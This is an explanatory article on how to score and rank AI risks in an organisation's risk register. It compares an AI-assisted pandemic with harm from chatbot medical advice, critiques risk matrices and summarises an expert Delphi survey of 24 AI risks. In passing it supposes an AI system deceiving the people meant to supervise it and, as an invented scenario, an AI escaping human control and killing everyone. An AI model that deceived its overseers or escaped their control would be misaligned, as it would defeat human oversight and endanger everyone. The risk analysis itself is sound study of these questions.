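# Ranking catastrophic and everyday AI risks in one risk register

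## What a risk register does and the two kinds of AI risk it must hold

A risk register is a regularly updated list of things that could go wrong, with a description, score, owner and planned response for each. Companies, charities, project teams and government departments keep them, often in a spreadsheet, and managers use the scores to decide what to deal with first. Organisations that build, buy or oversee artificial intelligence now have reason to keep registers for AI too. This can be difficult because, unlike most project registers, an AI register may have to include both an improbable event that could kill millions of people and a problem that occurs every day but does little harm to most of the people it affects.

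The steps behind a risk register are fairly standard. Under *Risk management* (2018), the general guideline of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates them, treats those that need it, and then monitors and reviews the results. Analysis concerns how likely a risk is and how bad it would be. Evaluation is a separate judgement, which *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes as establishing whether a risk is acceptable or needs treatment. That judgement requires a limit on acceptable risk, which has to be set outside the register.

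The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) shows the routine in practice. A team, ideally under a named AI governance officer, works through nine categories of risk, including finance, fairness and security. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiplies the two scores, and compares the result with the department's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take. The team can then avoid, limit, transfer or accept the risk, and it reviews the risk when the system changes. The scales suit a department that is buying software. The lowest likelihood band covers every probability under 5%, and "catastrophic" impact begins at a loss of £1 million. An epidemic and a £1.1 million loss would therefore get the same impact score. This is one of several known faults of the risk matrix, the grid of likelihood and severity bands behind such scores.

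### An AI-assisted pandemic and a chatbot's medical advice

A risk register at a health ministry or an AI company could plausibly include both a pandemic started with an AI system's help and overreliance on a chatbot's medical advice. To start the pandemic, someone might use a language model to get laboratory advice that would otherwise have to come from a trained virologist. This is a catastrophic tail risk, meaning a low-probability event whose harm would be extremely large, such as millions of deaths. Overreliance happens when people trust a chatbot's answer about chest pain or a dose and act on it when they should have seen a doctor. It is a diffuse harm, which occurs often and affects many people, usually a little each, without a single identifiable event.

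Nobody has observed an AI-enabled pandemic, so its probability has to come from judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Leading models now outperform expert virologists on such a test, so part of the condition is no longer hypothetical.

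Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, summed over the possible outcomes. With a single outcome of 100,000 deaths, an annual probability of 0.3% gives 0.003 × 100,000 = 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% gives 1,500. These figures are averages. Almost every year would have no deaths from this source, and a rare year would have 100,000 or more.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed death toll. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a lone-attacker scenario in which AI assistance raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. That rise is smaller than the one the specialists gave, but it results in 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, ten times the 1,200 implied by their figures, because the modelled epidemic is larger and works out at about 1.4 million deaths on average.

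The same formula applies to the medical advice, but across many users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 million people a year act on a chatbot's health advice and one in 100,000 of them dies as a result. Expected deaths are again 1,500, but in this case the actual total would be close to 1,500 every year. Real inputs are easy to get wrong. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an illustrative calculation that multiplies a 1% chance of incorrect medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000 to get an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. That holds only if every wrong answer leads to a claim, and most presumably do not.

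So the two entries can tie on expected deaths and still differ on nearly everything else.

| | AI-assisted pandemic | Overreliance on medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3% to 1.5% a year in the specialists' median forecasts | Near certainty that some users come to harm; the unknown is how many |
| People affected | 100,000 deaths at the forecast's threshold, possibly millions | Potentially millions of users exposed, a small share of them harmed |
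| Harm per person | Death or serious illness | Usually none or slight, occasionally death |
| Evidence | Forecasts, models and laboratory trials, but no instance | Individual cases, with cause hard to establish |
| Reversibility | One event may do most of the damage before anyone can respond | Developers can correct the product, though not the deaths |
| Event or rate | Event | Rate |

The evidence is weak for both kinds of risk, in different ways. Estimates of extreme risks vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of language models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median answer was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some of that variation is to be expected, because existential risk is more extreme and less clearly defined than an epidemic of 100,000 deaths. Still,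 an expected-harm figure based on such a range could be zero or far larger than any other in the register.

Indirect evidence can help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial of AI assistance with laboratory work. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so conformity may partly explain the change.

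Overreliance has the opposite problem, because there may be many cases and very little proof. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, identify attribution and measurement as difficulties. If a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. An average over all users can hide a group that the product harms. For medical advice, a fair count must also weigh the deaths against cases where the same chatbot may have sent people to hospital in time. Li and colleagues argue that this uncertainty calls for better-designed studies and should not automatically lower a risk's priority. Their position paper borrows mechanisms from social media research and gives reasons to look for accumulating harm from chatbots, but it does not measure any.

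Reversibility only partly separates catastrophic AI risks from everyday ones. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, observe that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe because nobody could apply the lesson. A company that notices deaths from bad medical advice can change how its chatbot answers the next user. But societies also recover from epidemics and can learn from them, so the argument applies fully only to the most extreme catastrophes. Calling a risk "catastrophic" does not establish that it is that extreme. Grey and Segerie use the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, while Koessler and Schuett use it loosely to mean harm on the scale of several million deaths.

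The two kinds of risk also differ in whether they involve a distinct event that a register can record. *The Orange Book*, the UK government's general guidance on risk for public bodies, has staff describe each risk as a cause, an event and a consequence. A pandemic fits that form, but overreliance does not, because "a user comes to harm this year" is practically certain and does not indicate whether ten people die or ten thousand. The owner of the entry can rewrite it as an event, such as "more than 1,000 users die in a year" or "a regulator fines us", but somebody has to choose the threshold of 1,000, and the fine replaces harm to users with harm to the organisation.

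### Ranking, accepting and allocating

People often use a single column of scores to decide which risks are largest, which are acceptable, and where to put effort. The UK government's general guidance treats these as separate decisions. Staff need a common standard to compare risks across an organisation. They then judge each risk against the organisation's appetite for risk, and choose a treatment by weighing its benefits against its costs and disadvantages.

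The two entries show why ranking a risk should be separate from deciding whether to accept it. Ranked by expected deaths, they tie at 1,500 a year, though treating them as equal is a value judgement that 100,000 deaths at once are no worse than the same number spread over decades. A ministry might still accept the chatbot's 1,500 deaths if the same advice saved more lives than were lost, but refuse an equal expected toll from a pandemic because it would not tolerate any appreciable chance of one. Such a limit, set in advance and independent of a risk's rank, is a tolerance criterion.

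How to allocate money depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that spending $1 million on making the chatbot refer people with dangerous symptoms to a doctor prevents 300 deaths a year, while spending the same sum on laboratory security cuts the probability of the epidemic by a hundredth, or 15 expected deaths. The chatbot work should get the money even if the register ranks the epidemic first. A cheap and effective biosecurity measure would reverse the result without requiring a change in either entry's score.

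Some attempts to measure AI risk explicitly stay within these boundaries. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities into additional expected harm per year. The result can inform where a company might set a threshold, but the paper states that it does not determine whether to release a model. That caution is justified because the inputs are the paper's own illustrative estimates.

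### How mixed a full list is

The largest collection of candidate risks for a register is probably the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The pandemic belongs in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Medical advice belongs under "overreliance and unsafe use", whose definition mentions medical emergencies. Other subdomains cover toxic content, environmental harm, fraud, and the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient. Some, such as governance failure and competitive dynamics, are conditions that make other harms more likely, so anyone who scored all 24 subdomains and added up the results would count some harm twice.

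*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,612 risks in its April 2025 version. The average source document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covered 19, so an organisation that copies its list from one framework will probably miss most of the field. Weapons and mass harm came up in 57% of documents, and overreliance in 32%. These percentages reflect what authors chose to write about, not how likely or severe the risks are.

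The repository can supply material for a register but is not one itself, because it has no risk owners or planned responses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative keeps expert judgements of severity, reported incidents and possible mitigations in separate collections.

Manipulation appears in the definitions of five subdomains on this list: influence at scale, fraud and targeted manipulation, overreliance, AI systems that pursue their own goals, and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that talks a lonely customer into a subscription does a small everyday harm, but if a system used the same skill to deceive the people meant to supervise it, that could be a step toward catastrophe.

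### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, argues that everyday harms can themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. The conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that existential risk from AI comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken the systems society depends on, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions come from many AI systems, each affecting only part of the economy or political life. As the disruptions spread, they reinforce one another and leave society less able to absorb further ones.

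A scenario set in 2040 illustrates the mechanism. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has worn away trust, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes it harder to restore order, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

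The scenario illustrates the interaction clearly, but it is a thought experiment, and not all of its elements are small. Private laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens, and the attack that sets off the collapse would be a disaster in any society. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weak evidence for the claim most important to the hypothesis, that civilisation could collapse and not recover.

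The more practical weakness is that an organisation acting on the accumulative hypothesis would have to recognise when manipulation or lost trust was nearing a dangerous level. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track threats to the banking system, and treats the problem's complexity as a reason to monitor it more closely. But the paper leaves it to other work to set critical thresholds, and lists early warning signals among the open questions. Its diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries, so a few good years would not show that the danger had passed.

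This makes the manipulation entry hard for its owner to score. The UK government warns in its general guidance that risks which look insignificant alone can interact to cause great damage, and it tells staff to rate consequences by the most severe credible scenario. If the owner considers Kasirzadeh's path credible, manipulation goes to the top of the severity scale, which defines what counts as minor or catastrophic. If not, the score includes nothing for manipulation's contribution to a later collapse. The owner has little evidence to justify a score in between until someone can describe what accumulation looks like while it is happening.

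## Scoring a rare catastrophe and an everyday harm on a risk matrix

An owner who has settled on a probability and a death toll for each entry still has to turn them into a score, usually with a risk matrix. An invented example shows how much that step can change the ranking. Suppose a ministry lists three risks for the coming year:

- Risk A is a 0.5% chance that someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills 2 million people.
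- Risk B is a 90% chance that bad medical advice from chatbots kills 400 people.
- Risk C is a 0.5% chance that an AI system escapes human control and kills everyone, about 8 billion people.

The ministry's matrix has five likelihood bands: under 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and over 25%. These bands come from the UK's National Risk Register. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) used the same ones in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* and noted that each covers probabilities about five times those of the one before. Severity bands 1 to 3 cover up to 99 deaths, band 4 covers 100 to 1 million, and band 5 covers anything higher. The cut at 100 has a precedent in the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where the third severity level covers 1 to 99 casualties. The ministry multiplies the two band numbers to get a score out of 25.

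| | Likelihood × severity | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pandemic | 2 × 5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| B: medical advice | 5 × 4 | 20 | 360 |
| C: extinction | 2 × 5 | 10 | 40 million |

Medical advice ranks first on the matrix but has the fewest expected deaths. The pandemic and extinction get the same score, though their expected deaths differ by a factor of 4,000.

Small choices by the ministry can change these scores. If severity band 5 began at 10 million deaths, the pandemic would drop to 8 and extinction would stay at 10. The pandemic would score higher over a longer period, because a 0.5% annual chance grows to about 5% over ten years (a score of 15) and 26% over sixty (a score of 25). Medical advice would stay at 20, because it is already in the top likelihood band and even sixty years of deaths would not take it out of severity band 4. Koessler and Schuett tell companies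 to specify a time horizon for this scale. They also warn that describing a risk in more detail produces more entries with lower ratings. If the ministry split the pandemic into ten equally likely routes of attack, each would have a probability of 0.05% and a score of 5, so people who study a catastrophe closely could lower its rank by describing it in more detail.

### Removing the cap on severity

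The ministry could drop the bands and rank risks by expected deaths, which puts no cap on severity. In practice, extinction would then top the list whenever the ministry included it. Even at a probability of one in a million, extinction would account for 8,000 expected deaths, 22 times as many as medical advice. The two would tie only at a probability of about one in 22 million, and nobody can reliably distinguish a probability that small from one a thousand times smaller when the event has no precedent.

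A risk matrix can understate large differences in risk. Cutting the probability of extinction from 0.5% to one in a million reduces expected deaths by a factor of 5,000 but only halves the score, from 10 to 5.

Both methods contain a value judgement. With the cap, the ministry treats 8 billion deaths as no worse than slightly over a million, which few people would defend. Without it, the ministry treats a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as equivalent to 8,000 certain deaths, which many people would also reject. Converting deaths to money would not change the ranking if every death had the same price. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction makes the harm larger still, with no obvious upper limit.

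### Cox's case against risk matrices

In the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined mathematically how well matrix ratings agree with the underlying quantities. He found that typical matrices have poor resolution and can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%.

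In the ministry's matrix, medical advice is in a cell for risks with a probability above 25% and a toll of 100 to 1 million deaths, which means anywhere from 25 to 1 million expected deaths. The cell that holds the pandemic and extinction covers 2,000 to 80 million expected deaths. These ranges overlap, so the cells alone don't show which risk is larger.

Cox uses the term "range compression" for giving very different risks the same rating, as in the tie between the pandemic and extinction. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), which summarises a paper by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives an example from the oil industry. If the top band for financial losses starts at $20 million, a $20 million loss gets the same rating as a $50 billion loss, which is about the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil spill.

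A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One releases an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other releases 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency band, but the 10-pound leak gets a higher severity rating and so a higher overall rating.

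The military standard ranks the frequent, small harm too low, while the ministry's matrix ranks catastrophes too low, for a similar reason. The military standard has no frequency band high enough to show that one leak happens 840 times as often as the other, and the ministry's matrix has no severity band high enough for extinction. Risk matrices therefore have no fixed bias for or against catastrophes, and which risks they rank too low depends on whether the frequency scale or the severity scale runs out first.

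Moving the boundaries cannot remove the problem entirely. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains that risks with equal expected harm lie along a curve, while the cells of a matrix have straight edges, so the curves always cut across cells. Cox worked out what a matrix must look like if risks with the highest rating always have more expected harm than those with the lowest, and if small changes never move a risk directly between those two ratings. Every cell in the lowest likelihood row has to get the lowest rating, because that row includes probabilities close to zero, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would get the same rating as a trivial mishap.

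#### When the worst risks are also the rarest

Cox's most serious result concerns lists of risks in which frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so worse outcomes tend to be rarer. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it using a matrix with two bands on each axis, high and low. A risk that is high on one axis and low on the other gets a medium rating. In their example, frequency = z − severity.

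Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, the bands divide at 0.5, and each risk's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A risk with a severity of 0.375 and a frequency of 0.375 is rated low, although the product of the two is about 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.65 and a frequency of 0.1 is rated medium, but its product is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one. The matrix therefore puts every such pair in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

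In a register that mixes tail risks with diffuse harms, frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated, with most entries either rare and severe or common and mild. Cox gives such a mix as an example of negative correlation, in a passage that Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) reproduces. Vatanpour and colleagues add that risk management has already made many serious hazards rarer. Few people register harms that are both rare and trivial, which probably strengthens the correlation.

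But the correlation does not guarantee bad rankings. Vatanpour and colleagues tested this on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, close to the minimum of −1. Range compression was clear, as the low category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. However, the matrix never placed a real infection in a higher category than one with a larger risk. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added hypothetical infections based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, got a medium rating, while a real virus with a value of 3 got a low one. The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical effect in this case. Their matrix had logarithmic bands, which may have helped.

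### Adding scores from logarithmic bands

Some of these errors come from multiplying the band numbers. The numbers are ordinal, so they give an order but not a size, and Krisper objects that multiplication has no defined meaning on such a scale. For example, the ranking can depend on which end the numbering starts from. A risk with scores of 4 and 2 gets 8, and a risk with scores of 3 and 3 gets 9, so the second ranks as worse. If the ministry numbered its bands from the other end, with 1 as the worst, the products would still be 8 and 9, but the first risk would rank as worse.

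People still multiply such scores. A report on radiotherapy checks, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), acknowledges that multiplying them can distort priorities, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company's framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64, and criticises it for not explaining where the component scores come from. The score depends partly on how suddenly a hazard appears, so a harm that builds up slowly scores lower.

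A better method is to make each band a fixed multiple of the one below and add the scores. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues that logarithmic scales of this kind better separate hazards that differ greatly in size. Adding works because of a basic property of logarithms:

log(probability × deaths) = log(probability) + log(deaths)

If every band is ten times the one below, each extra point means roughly ten times the expected harm. The ministry could score severity by the number of digits in the death toll, which is 3 for 400 deaths and 10 for 8 billion. It could score likelihood as 7 for probabilities of 10% or more, 6 for 1 to 10%, and one point less for each further tenfold drop.

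| | Likelihood + severity | Total | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction at 0.5% | 5 + 10 | 15 | 40 million |
| Pandemic at 0.5% | 5 + 7 | 12 | 10,000 |
| Extinction at one in a million | 2 + 10 | 12 | 8,000 |
| Medical advice at 90% | 7 + 3 | 10 | 360 |

The order now matches expected deaths, except that two nearly equal risks are tied. But a total of 12 can still mean anything from 1,000 to 100,000 expected deaths, so two risks one point apart may be in the wrong order. Risks two or more points apart are always in the right order if the estimates are correct and every band has an upper and a lower limit.

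Both changes are necessary. Adding the ministry's original band numbers would give 7 for the pandemic, 9 for medical advice and 7 for extinction. The order would stay the same as before because severity band 4 covers a 10,000-fold range, while each likelihood band is about five times the one below it. Multiplying the new scores would put medical advice, at 21, just above a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, at 20.

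This approach has precedents. According to Krisper, the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 adds scores for severity, exposure and controllability, all on logarithmic scales. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, where there is too little data for precise probabilities. Its six severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic harm.

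#### The open-ended top band

Logarithmic scoring still fails if the top band has no upper limit. If the ministry's new severity scale ended with a band of "1 million deaths or more", the pandemic and extinction would both score 12 again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes graded bands, starting with 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, but its example range ends at 10 million deaths, and extinction would kill 800 times as many people.

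Koessler and Schuett suggest adding a "global" severity level above "catastrophic". On the ministry's original matrix, a sixth level for extinction would raise extinction's score from 10 to 12, which separates it from the pandemic but leaves it well below medical advice at 20. They also suggest giving severity more weight than likelihood when setting priorities. That could put extinction first, but the ranking would depend on how much extra weight someone chose to give severity.

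For deaths, the ministry can cap the scale at the world's population. Lost trust and manipulation have no equivalent maximum and no agreed unit of measurement. The likelihood scale has a similar problem at the bottom, because zero has no logarithm. Some AI researchers put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0%, and the ministry would have to choose a lowest band for those estimates. Each tenfold change in the probability assigned to that band would change extinction's score by one point.

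### The defence of risk matrices

Defenders of risk matrices reply that critics judge them as calculators, which they were never meant to be. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, argues that they show relative priority, support decisions without making them, and prompt discussions that can be more useful than the rating itself. Talbot, who helped build software for making risk matrices, gives the hypothetical example of a leaking pipe in an office kitchen. The assessors first rate a minor injury from a slip as unlikely, but using the matrix prompts them to check past incident reports, where they find more than seven cases in ten years.

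This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix in a meeting. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices for starting discussions, as long as the results inform decisions rather than determine them. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to AI companies, including for comparing catastrophic risks with other kinds, but acknowledge that the priority scale always involves value judgements.

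Talbot's defence of the ranking itself is weaker. Talbot says a risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth. But the pandemic and extinction both score 10 out of 25 on the ministry's matrix. If the register also contained ten everyday harms with scores of 12 or more, neither catastrophe would make the top ten, and a meeting that covered only the top ten would not discuss them.

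There is also little evidence that matrices improve decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that they do. Sutherland and colleagues later ran two online experiments in which 2,699 people in total compared hypothetical flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix did not do significantly better than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, labelling the bands 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5 raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18. This change is easy to make, though the participants were members of the public and still got many questions wrong. The experiments tested understanding of a finished matrix, so they do not show whether the discussion involved in making one is useful.

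Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, objects that the colours and scores also hide the preferences of whoever designed them. In a US Army matrix that Wall reproduces, a catastrophic outcome that almost never happens scores 2.8 and a negligible one that is almost certain scores 2.6. The scores weight severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4, without a stated reason. People using such a matrix could go through every entry without discussing the weights.

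Another common defence is that organisations need matrices because they lack the data for anything more quantitative. Wall replies that a matrix itself depends on subjective estimates of likelihood and severity, and that experts would be more useful building a model of how the harm arises. For an unprecedented AI catastrophe, such a model would also rest largely on judgement. But somebody at the ministry had to believe the pandemic's probability was between 0.2% and 1% to put it in the second likelihood band. The ministry can write that range and the estimated death toll next to the score, so people at the meeting can see that two entries marked 10 differ by a factor of 4,000.

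## How 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on one severity scale

The ministry could ask specialists to spread their probabilities for each risk over all the severity bands instead of choosing one. An entry might then have a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of something much milder. Alexander Saeri and colleagues did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. Their 24 risks are the subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, so the experts rated bioweapons, discrimination and overreliance on chatbots on the same scale.

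### Three rounds of anonymous ratings

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts anonymously answers the same questions several times. After each round, the experts see the spread of ratings and the reasons behind them, and can revise their answers. Anonymity should reduce deference to well-known colleagues. By reading the written reasons, experts can also discover that they disagree only because they read a definition differently. Disagreement that remains after several rounds is therefore more likely to be real.

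The three rating rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk. The ratings predate the AI advances of 2026, so some of the probabilities would probably be different now.

For each risk, an expert distributed 100 points over five severity levels to show how likely each level was within five years. Ten points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% probability. Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

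The severity scale defines each level for ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
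| 2 Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Saeri and colleagues adapted the ten areas from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree much more readily on whether tangible harm has happened. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, such as a broken arm. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm or loss of trust, usually cannot be observed directly. Their framework left severity to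 future versions, so Saeri and colleagues had to get their thresholds elsewhere, partly from a scale by Simon Mylius. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using a language model to rate reported AI incidents on a similar scale.

### The highest-rated risks

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophic harm of 10% or more within five years. The researchers ranked the risks by mean severity, the average level from 1 to 5. These were the top five, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

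| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophic, business as usual | Catastrophic, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

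"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are good at things like deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. An AI-assisted bioweapon could belong in either. "Competitive dynamics" is the race to release AI systems quickly. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation has its own entry.

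Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment).

Diffuse harms therefore stayed near the top of this list. False information and power centralisation made the top five by severity, and experts thought environmental harm and inequality were among the hardest risks to bring below 10%. One panellist argued that inequality is deeply entrenched in economic and social systems. Another pointed out that the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes concentrated power hard to reverse.

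The comparison between scenarios is fairly loose. The researchers kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The probability of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by 10 percentage points, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because experts considered that risk easier to reduce or because its probability started higher. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the results do not show where a ministry's money would do the most good.

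### What counts as catastrophic

Diffuse harms scored high partly because a risk can reach the top severity level without killing anyone. A million deaths, a $100 billion loss and global democratic collapse all count as catastrophic. The researchers acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

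Even the two columns with numbers are inconsistent with each other. Level 3 starts at one casualty or $1 million, and level 4 in effect starts at 100 casualties or $100 million, so both imply about $1 million per casualty. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies only $100,000 per death. Anyone who uses the ranking accepts these exchange rates, even though the panel did not have to endorse them.

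The mismatch was larger in the pilot, in which six experts explained their thinking aloud as they took the survey. The catastrophic level then began at a loss of $10 billion, which works out to $10,000 per death. The pilot showed that this threshold was too low, because some of the harms already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion. A $50 billion loss therefore has no level, and one panellist asked where to put it.

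Several panellists wrote of a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which does not appear on the scale. They had presumably divided the scale's $100 billion threshold by the five years of the forecast. If so, they were adding up many small losses, and a common crime could count as catastrophic without any single disastrous event. One of them wrote that AI-enabled scams had already passed $20 billion. Another panellist calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would lose $100 billion if they were all out of work for a year. That loss would be catastrophic on this scale even if society as a whole were flourishing.

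Adding up losses is a sensible way to count diffuse harm, most of which a scale limited to single events would miss. But the total depends on what the experts compare it with. A panellist who rated unequal performance across groups gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The panellist asked whether to count all those deaths or only the deaths beyond those expected without the formula. For some of these patients, the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance does not cover. The scale has no rule for which deaths to count, so two experts could agree on every fact and still choose different levels.

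According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, when a risk could cause several types of harm, experts also had to rate it at the highest severity level that any of them reached. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused thousands of families, put many of them into debt and disproportionately accused immigrants. Under this rule, the more severe of the two harms, debt or discrimination, would set the rating, and the other would add nothing. Experts therefore don't have to add debt to discrimination, but a risk that does substantial damage in all ten areas gets the same level as one that does it in a single area.

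### How averaging hides the tail

Dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% probability of catastrophe and false information had 12.8%, yet their mean severities were 3.49 and 3.44. The mean multiplies each level by its probability and adds the results:

mean severity = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅

For dangerous capabilities, the catastrophic level contributes 5 × 0.215, or about 1.08. The other 78.5% of the probability contributes the remaining 2.41, an average level of about 3.1. For false information, the catastrophic level contributes 0.64, and the rest of the probability averages about 3.2. The panel thought false information was less likely to be catastrophic but slightly more severe on average otherwise, and the two differences nearly cancelled out.

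They cancel out only because every step on the scale counts as one point. Two invented risks show how this affects a ranking. The last column uses the smallest death toll at each level: none for minor, 1 for substantial, 100 for severe and 1 million for catastrophic.

| | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 3.5 | About 200,000 |
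| Risk Y | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.5 | About 100,000 |

The two risks tie on mean severity, but X has twice the expected deaths. This is another form of range compression.

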